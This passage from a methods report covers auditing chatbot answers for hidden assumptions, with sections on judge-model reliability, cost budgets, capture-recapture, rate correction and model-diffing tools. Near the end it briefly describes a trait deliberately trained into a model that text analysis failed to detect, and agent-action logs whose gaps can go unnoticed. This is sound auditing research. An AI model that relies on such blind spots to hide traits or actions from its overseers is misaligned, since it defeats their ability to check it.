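The analysts' kappa of −0.02 on the same question has a different cause. On average, only 69 percent of them chose the most common answer. A two-to-one split among three analysts gives 67 percent, so they must have split this way on nearly every article. GPT-4o's runs nearly always agreed and the three analysts seldom all did, yet their kappas are almost the same, and only the counts behind them show the difference. An auditor can avoid the problem by first trying the options on a few texts and changing them if one option fits nearly everything.

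### What repeated runs measure

On the other seven questions, GPT-4o's kappa between runs ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 and was always higher than the analysts'. Cristiano and Giovannetti warn that this stability does not mean the answers are correct. For euphemisms, an average of 91 percent of GPT-4o's answers about an article agreed with one another, but its most common answer matched the analysts' majority for only 67 percent of articles.

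The two kappas also measure different things. One measures agreement among three analysts, who bring different knowledge and habits to a text. The other measures agreement among five runs of one model with the same training and prompt, which is more like one analyst answering the questions five times. For a fair comparison, each analyst would have had to answer again a few weeks later, after forgetting the first answers. The closest equivalent to agreement between analysts would be agreement between GPT-4o and Llama 4.

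Taking the most common answer from several runs corrects a model's occasional mistakes but makes its habitual ones more frequent. If a model gives the right answer on a passage 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 94 percent of the time. If it is right only 20 percent of the time, because it misunderstands what a euphemism is, the majority will be right about 6 percent of the time.

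### When the analysts are divided

The models are marked against a majority vote among three analysts, which can depend on one person's judgement. If two analysts say that an article dehumanizes Palestinians and the third says that it dehumanizes nobody, a model that agrees with the third is marked wrong. In 9 of the 240 decisions, all three analysts gave different answers, and the most experienced analyst's answer became the standard. Cristiano and Giovannetti define accuracy as agreement with a negotiated human consensus, and do not claim that the consensus is objectively correct.

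They also calculated a "soft" score that keeps the analysts' disagreement. For article i, let pᵢ(k) be the share of analysts who chose option k and qᵢ(k) the share of the model's runs that did. With N articles, the score is:

SCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k) qᵢ(k)

The soft score is the probability that a randomly chosen analyst and a randomly chosen model run give the same answer. GPT-4o's soft scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 and were lower than its scores against the majority on every question.

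Part of this drop is unavoidable. When analysts split two to one, even a model that always chooses the majority answer gets a soft score of 2/3. A model whose runs reproduced the split exactly would score lower, at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The soft score therefore takes disagreement among analysts into account but does not reward a model for reproducing it.

Comparing the soft score with how often pairs of analysts agreed gives a better idea of how well the model did. The published figures are detailed enough to make this comparison for the five questions whose options have no natural order.

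| Question | Two analysts agreed | GPT-4o agreed with an analyst | Llama 4 agreed with an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the attack | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| Main agent | 64% | 78% | 66% |
| Main target | 73% | 60% | 32% |
| Function of the headline | 78% | 84% | 65% |
| Dehumanized group | 54% | 58% | 51% |

GPT-4o agreed with the analysts about as often as they agreed with one another, or more often, on every question here except the main target. For dehumanization, it scored 58 percent, while two experts agreed on only 54 percent of articles. This does not show that GPT-4o is as good as an expert, because a model can agree with several analysts by favouring common answers, and an expert would be unlikely to make the mistakes over "Zionist aggression" and "carnage". The analysts' disagreement also limits what the test can show about either model.

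A majority vote among analysts is an especially weak standard for naturalized assumptions, because most analysts will tend to miss an assumption that most people take for granted. If only one of three analysts notices that a chatbot treats home ownership as the goal, a model that flags the same assumption loses a point.

Cristiano and Giovannetti chose analysts who were not aligned with either side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This reduces the risk of partisan coding, but supporters of each side might notice assumptions that neutral readers miss. An auditor who includes supporters could ask dissenters to explain their answers and put disputed passages in a separate category. The auditor could then check whether the model found the undisputed assumptions and which readers' answers it matched on the disputed passages.

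Researchers can repeat the study with a current model because Cristiano and Giovannetti published their questions, prompts and raw answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025, so newer models may well do better on euphemisms and quoted speech. The analysts' low agreement would still make any improvement hard to measure on some questions.

### Whether models should do this work

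Even an accurate model might not be a suitable critical analyst. DeJeu raised this question in a 2025 essay, *Can (and Should) LLMs Perform Critical Discourse Analysis?*, which focuses on sensitive material such as racist hate speech. According to Cristiano and Giovannetti's summary, DeJeu accepts that models can carry out many kinds of analysis on many kinds of text, but the role they should have, and whether they should work alone or alongside people, remain unsettled.

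In *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best*, Brookes (2024) gives two reasons for keeping people in charge of concordance analysis, a central task. The first is that ChatGPT performed poorly in the study he wrote with Curry and Baker, though he expects researchers to repeat the test as models improve. The second is that reading concordance lines brings analysts closer to the language than any other corpus technique, letting them notice unexpected patterns and test whether a statistic means what it seems to mean.

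Better models would weaken the first reason but not necessarily the second. An analyst who receives only a finished list of assumptions can't easily see what the model passed over or discover that the question was badly framed. Marchi and Taylor, by contrast, could resolve their apparent contradiction because both knew the passages behind their conclusions and could see that they had meant different things by journalists talking about themselves.

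## Cost and coverage of each method

Suppose a company wants to audit 10,000 chatbot answers about housing, each 400 words long. That is 4 million words, far more than one analyst can read closely in a few weeks. The company could use corpus statistics with concordance reading, have experts code every answer, have a language model judge them, or combine the three.

### A worked budget

The budget below uses round figures. They are assumptions, not survey results, and an auditor should replace them with local ones.

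- A trained analyst costs $50 an hour.
- Coding a complete answer takes 10 minutes. Reading it takes less than two, and the analyst spends the rest marking passages, applying the projection test and deciding whether the content is contestable.
- Reading a concordance line takes 30 seconds.
- The judge model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token here is a word or part of a word).

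Every route needs a codebook. Writing it, trying it out and training the coders takes 60 hours, or $3,000.

For full expert coding, one person codes all 10,000 answers and a second person codes 1,000 of them to measure agreement. They then discuss each of those 1,000 answers for one minute. In total, this takes 1,867 hours.

The judge reads a 1,450-token rubric with each 550-token answer and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, quotations and verdicts. One pass through the corpus uses 20 million input tokens ($60) and 10 million output tokens ($150). The budget includes $630 for three passes, two by the same judge and one by a judge from another company. To validate the judge, two people independently code 400 answers and discuss them, which takes 147 hours and costs about $7,300.

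| Task (hours) | Statistics and concordances | Full expert coding | Model judge | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook and training | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Preparing text and running programs | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| Reading concordance lines | 50 | – | – | 20 |
| Opening answers for context | 25 | – | – | – |
| Writing and testing the judge's prompt | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Coding complete answers | – | 1,867 | 147 | 147 |
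| Reading without a codebook | – | – | – | 50 |
| Total hours | 155 | 1,927 | 237 | 327 |
| Labour | $7,750 | $96,300 | $11,800 | $16,300 |
| Model fees | – | – | $630 | $630 |
| Total cost | $7,750 | $96,300 | $12,500 | $17,000 |

Model fees are only about 5 percent of the cost of the judge route, and validating the judge costs more than ten times as much as running it. Even at ten times the token price, the total would be about $18,100, less than a fifth of the cost of full coding. Small models can be much cheaper than the budget assumes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $11.02 for 72 million tokens from GPT-4o-mini at January 2025 prices, or about 15 cents per million. Switching to such a model would save this audit a few hundred dollars, which would not be worthwhile if the cheaper judge made more mistakes.

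The result depends most on the coding time. If coding an answer took 5 minutes instead of 10, full expert coding would cost about $50,500, still roughly four times as much as the combination. Audit size also matters, because validating a judge costs the same however few answers the audit covers. Under these assumptions, full expert coding is cheaper than the combination for audits of fewer than about 950 answers.

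### What each route can find

No published study appears to have applied all four methods to the same texts, so the next table combines evidence from separate studies with what each method allows.

| Unstated value | Statistics and concordances | Full expert coding | Model judge | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered presuppositions | Those whose triggers the auditor searches for | Most, but coders may disagree about which are contestable | Some; published tests cover only parts of the task | Most of those in the codebook |
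| Loaded wording | Wording that recurs and is rarer in the reference text | Yes, including isolated cases | Yes when obvious; less reliable for euphemisms and quoted speech | Recurring and isolated cases |
| Repeated patterns across outputs | Yes | Only in categories the codebook includes | Only in categories the rubric includes | Yes |
| Missing alternatives | Those that the reference text mentions | Those the coders think of | Those the rubric names | Those from any of these sources |

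Full coding is the most expensive method, but it misses some things that the cheapest one catches. Someone coding the 7,000th answer will not remember that the model wrote "burdensome regulation" in the 40th, and may never notice that the model uses the phrase four times as often as people do. A judge that reads one answer at a time has the same limitation.

Missing alternatives are hard to find with any method because someone or something has to supply the alternative. If the reference corpus often mentions housing cooperatives, "cooperative" will appear among the negative keywords. If no reference corpus, codebook or reader mentions cooperatives, their absence will go unnoticed, however much is spent.

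### Capture-recapture

The calculation that estimates what two analysts both missed also works for two methods. Suppose corpus statistics find 60 contestable assumptions, expert readers find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The readers found half of the 60 that the statistics found. If they also found half of all the assumptions in the text, then their 50 are half of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

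The two lists together contain 80 different assumptions (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 were found by neither method.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this technique to a count of migrating fish in 1896. They also show how uncertain the answer is. For searches that stop after a set number of finds, they give these formulas for the average number missed and its variance, where A and B are the numbers on each list and M is the number on both:

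average missed = (A − M + 1)(B − M + 1) / (M − 2)

variance = (A − M + 1)(B − M + 1)(A − 1)(B − 1) / [(M − 2)²(M − 3)]

Auditors normally search for everything they can find, but the results are similar when the lists are long. With lists of 60 and 50, the formulas give an average of 23 missed assumptions and a standard deviation of 9, so the true number could easily be 15 or 35. Short lists are much less informative. With lists of 12 and 10 and an overlap of 6, the simple calculation gives 4 missed assumptions, while Webster and Kemp's formulas give about 9, with a standard deviation almost as large.

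All these formulas assume that the searches are independent and that every item is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low when methods miss the same things, as it is when analysts have similar backgrounds. Suppose a text contains 200 assumptions, half obvious and half subtle, and each method finds 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
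|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each method | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Found by neither | 1 | 64 | 65 |

The estimated total is 110 × 110 / 85, or about 142. The methods found 135 between them, so the auditor would conclude that they had missed 7 assumptions, when they had actually missed 65. The overlap is large because both methods found nearly all the obvious assumptions, so it is a poor measure of how well they find subtle ones. If neither method can detect a certain kind of assumption, adding a thousand of that kind to the text would not change the estimate.

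Software engineers have had this problem when estimating how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the models substantially underestimated the number of defects.

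The estimate can also be wrong without any warning in the output. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, took complete records of AI agents' actions, deleted entries from three logs, and tried to estimate the original number of actions. When entries disappeared independently, the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. Theodoro then made entries a fifth more likely to disappear if they were for actions that one of the logs could not record. The interval contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, but was barely wider than before.

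Other errors make the estimate too high. One is failing to match two descriptions of the same assumption. If the auditor does not realize that "everyone wants to own a home" and "renting is a temporary stage" express the same view, the overlap shrinks. An overlap of 25 instead of 30 raises the estimated total from 100 to 120. False positives also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the precision of the other list. A second list with 80 percent precision would make the estimate 25 percent too high.

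The estimate also rises when the methods specialize in different things. If statistics find mostly repeated wording and readers find mostly missing alternatives, their findings may overlap little for that reason alone. The auditor should therefore estimate each kind of unstated value separately and treat the results as rough. Planting known assumptions in the text is a useful second check.

### Rare positives

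An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity (recall) of 95 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, meaning that it correctly passes 95 percent of the passages that contain no contestable presupposition. The table shows the results for 10,000 passages.

| Passages that are positive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
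| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

When 5 percent of passages are positive, only half of this detector's alarms are correct. The best system in the IMPOLS competition was about as accurate, but half of its test excerpts were positive, so its score corresponds to the top row of the table. In an audit of ordinary chatbot answers, the share of positives will usually be closer to that in the bottom row.

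Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching a few extra positives. When 5 percent of passages contain the assumption, raising specificity to 99 percent increases precision from 50 to 83 percent, while raising sensitivity to 99 percent increases it only to 51 percent. A rubric for rare assumptions should therefore include many examples that look like positives but are not, such as a passage that attributes the phrase "the failure of rent control" to a landlords' group.

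Passing every alarm to a second detector would also help if the two made independent mistakes. An equally accurate second detector would then confirm 451 of the 475 correct alarms and only 24 of the 475 false ones, raising precision to 95 percent. But model judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, according to the design effect formula.

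*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 judges with human labels on three sets of language inference questions. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce far fewer than one such item. Some items may just have been hard, so this does not prove that the judges shared a bias. Using a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language models, were wrong on many of the same cases. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

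### Correcting a measured rate

If a judge flags 20 percent of answers, the share that really contain the assumption may be higher or lower. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

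With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, this gives:

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17 percent

Calculating the total number of flags confirms the result. If 1,667 of 10,000 answers contain the assumption, the judge flags 1,167 of them and 833 of the 8,333 that do not, for a total of 2,000.

This judge's raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 25 percent and too low when it is above, so an auditor tracking a model through several updates would see smaller changes than occurred.

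The auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-coded answers, which adds uncertainty. With the 400 randomly drawn validation answers in the budget, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 11 to 22 percent. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 19.2 to 20.8 percent and exclude the true rate.

The 400 human-coded answers can also provide an estimate of the overall rate without the judge. If 67 of them contain the assumption, the interval is about 13 to 20 percent, which is narrower than the interval from the standard correction because the judge is fairly weak. A method called PPI++ uses the data better by adjusting the human-coded rate according to how often the judge flags those answers compared with the whole corpus. In this example, it would give about 14 to 20 percent. The judge is more useful for finding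 passages and for comparing many topics, where 400 human-coded answers would leave only a few per topic.

Comparisons between models can also mislead if a judge's error rates are estimated on one model's text and applied to another's, as Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose 20 percent of the answers from each of models A and B assume that rent control failed, but B's do so more subtly. The judge's sensitivity is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, with a specificity of 0.90 for both, so it flags 22 percent of A's answers and 18 percent of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 20 percent for A and 13 percent for B, which widens the false gap from 4 points to about 7.

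Fiedler found a real case in which using the same correction for two models reversed their ranking. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the corrected results indicated with apparent confidence that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well a judge separates positives from negatives. For one judge, Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and only 0.09 on the other's. An auditor who compares letters to landlords with letters to tenants should likewise validate the judge on both sets.

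### A combined design

A combined audit uses statistics to choose where to look, a judge to code the whole corpus, and people to measure the judge's errors. It could work as follows for the 10,000 housing answers.

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves. Use the first half to look for patterns and the second to test them.
2. Calculate keywords, negative keywords and collocations for the first half. Read about 2,400 concordance lines, including random samples of lines for words that did not stand out.
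3. Write each suspected assumption as a sentence that someone could dispute. Add passages that contain it and similar passages that do not. For a missing alternative, write a question such as "Does the answer mention any way to make renting secure?"
4. Have the judge code every answer and quote the words behind each verdict. A program then checks that the quotations appear in the answers.
5. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, mix them together, and have two experts code them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
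6. Use the experts' labels to estimate the true rate in each half, and report the second half's rate as the test of the pattern.
7. Ask three readers with different views on housing to read 100 random answers without the codebook and list anything it lacks. Add their findings to the rubric and run the judge again, for about $210.

Suppose the judge flags 2,000 of the 10,000 answers as presupposing that rent control failed. The experts code 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, and find the presupposition in 117 of the flagged ones and 12 of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of answers that contain it is:

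2,000 × 117/200 + 8,000 × 12/200 = 1,170 + 480 = 1,650

The estimated rate is 16.5 percent, with a confidence interval of about 13.5 to 19.5 percent. The experts measured the judge's mistakes on the corpus itself, so the calculation does not rely on error rates from another model or topic. Checking only flagged answers would have removed 830 false alarms but missed the 480 cases among the unflagged answers.

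Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, because there are four times as many of them. Coding about 130 flagged answers and 270 unflagged ones would therefore be slightly better.

The sample in step 5 measures mistakes only on assumptions listed in the codebook, so the open reading in step 7 is also necessary, especially for assumptions that the judge and the experts share with the audited model. A hundred answers are enough to reveal common omissions but not rare ones. An assumption that appears in 3 percent of answers has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in the sample, compared with about 26 percent for one that appears in 0.3 percent of answers.

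### Automated searches for differences

Newer programs can do part of the searching in step 2. They produce phrases that describe how two sets of text differ, such as "more formal" or "criticizes oil companies", instead of lists of words.

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers from two models and propose traits on which the models differed. Two judge models then scored answer pairs on each trait, with the answers shown in both orders. The program discarded traits on which the judges' agreement (kappa) was below 0.2 or which barely separated the models. It then looked for further traits in the pairs where it could not yet tell the models apart.

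VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and found that Llama used more humour and formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the traits it found, the method could predict which model wrote an answer with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for a ready-made list of traits, and which answer users preferred with 61 percent accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with ten differences between ChatGPT and human answers that 200 annotators had helped to identify. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it interprets questions literally where people infer a hidden meaning. Repeated runs can also produce different traits.

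Movva and colleagues' HypotheSAEs relies less on a language model. It has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. This is a small neural network that describes each text with a few active features out of many, and the features often correspond to recognizable concepts.
2. Use a statistical model to select the features that best predict a label, such as a speaker's party.
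3. Show a language model texts that activate a selected feature strongly and weakly, and have it describe the difference.

The researchers tested the method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 descriptions it produced, 45 significantly predicted the label in new texts, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. Running it on the speeches cost $1.29, while two methods that relied more on language models cost $11 and $70. A topic model, which groups similar texts, cost 19 cents.

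For the speeches, such a program also added information that a keyword list lacked. An earlier study had found that Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but a reader had to look up the context to learn why. HypotheSAEs produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". In a separate run that generated 100 descriptions, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped predict the speaker's party after the researchers accounted for the earlier study's phrases. An auditor could use the same method with "landlord version" and "tenant version" as the labels. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the second step to account for other variables, such as topic, that might explain a difference.

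Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a ready-made autoencoder attached to a language model that reads the text. Their method found larger differences between models than a language model found by comparing texts, and the language model's comparisons cost two to eight times as much. The method can also search for concepts that occur together, like a collocation search, but without depending on exact words. In one test, the researchers hid a few texts with artificial patterns, including conservative economic opinions in an academic tone, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered the patterns. When the researchers shuffled the texts, a language model found the patterns in some runs and missed them in others.

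An autoencoder can find only the concepts it has features for. The one that Jiang and colleagues used had descriptions for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, possibly because its developer had removed many harmful ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the technique is better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. For an audit, this would mean writing the codebook with an autoencoder and having a judge or people apply it.

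Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found less difference between the two approaches when they compared them directly. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, they improved a method like VibeCheck and tested it against a version of Jiang and colleagues' method. The two were about equally accurate on new answers. The language-model method tended to describe general behaviour ("uses tables"), while the autoencoder method picked out details such as the characters that form a table.

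In one test, Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version that some of them had trained, in an earlier study, to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this unstated assumption, even with answers to 1,000 real users' prompts. The researchers found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption. It never appeared in the answers, so no analysis of the text could have found it. An auditor who suspects such an assumption needs prompts that would bring it out, such as requests for clothing advice or for a letter written in the user's name.

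Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues had more success with planted differences in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, then had their program compare its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. A language model proposed one difference for each group of prompts, and another tested it on new answers that weren't labeled by version. The program recovered the persona in every run, in an average of 65 percent of the prompt groups. A persona that a model is explicitly told to adopt is probably easier to detect than a naturalized assumption.

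Searching automatically for hundreds of patterns will also turn up some that do not exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* that searches using language models had false discovery rates (the expected share of reported patterns that are false) of 40 to 95 percent.

To reduce it, they tested each pattern on new outputs and converted the results into e-values, which measure the evidence against the possibility that the pattern is absent. An e-value works like the winnings from a $1 bet against that possibility, so a large one is unlikely unless the pattern is real. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10 percent, the k patterns that an auditor reports must each have an e-value of at least:

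10 × number of patterns tested / k

If the auditor tests 20 patterns and reports one, that pattern's e-value must be at least 200. If the auditor reports five, each must have an e-value of at least 40. This procedure lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10 percent target, but the searches found 36 percent fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries.

Part of this loss occurs because the auditor must fix the number of patterns in advance. Someone who allows for 100 patterns but tests only 20 has to meet a standard five times as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested and found more real patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. To make this valid, it restricts what information from earlier results the search program can use to choose the next pattern to test. An auditor whose experts will check every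 pattern can tolerate more false discoveries, though checking them takes the experts' time. Checking 100 reported patterns at 10 minutes each would cost about $830, even if 60 turned out to be false.
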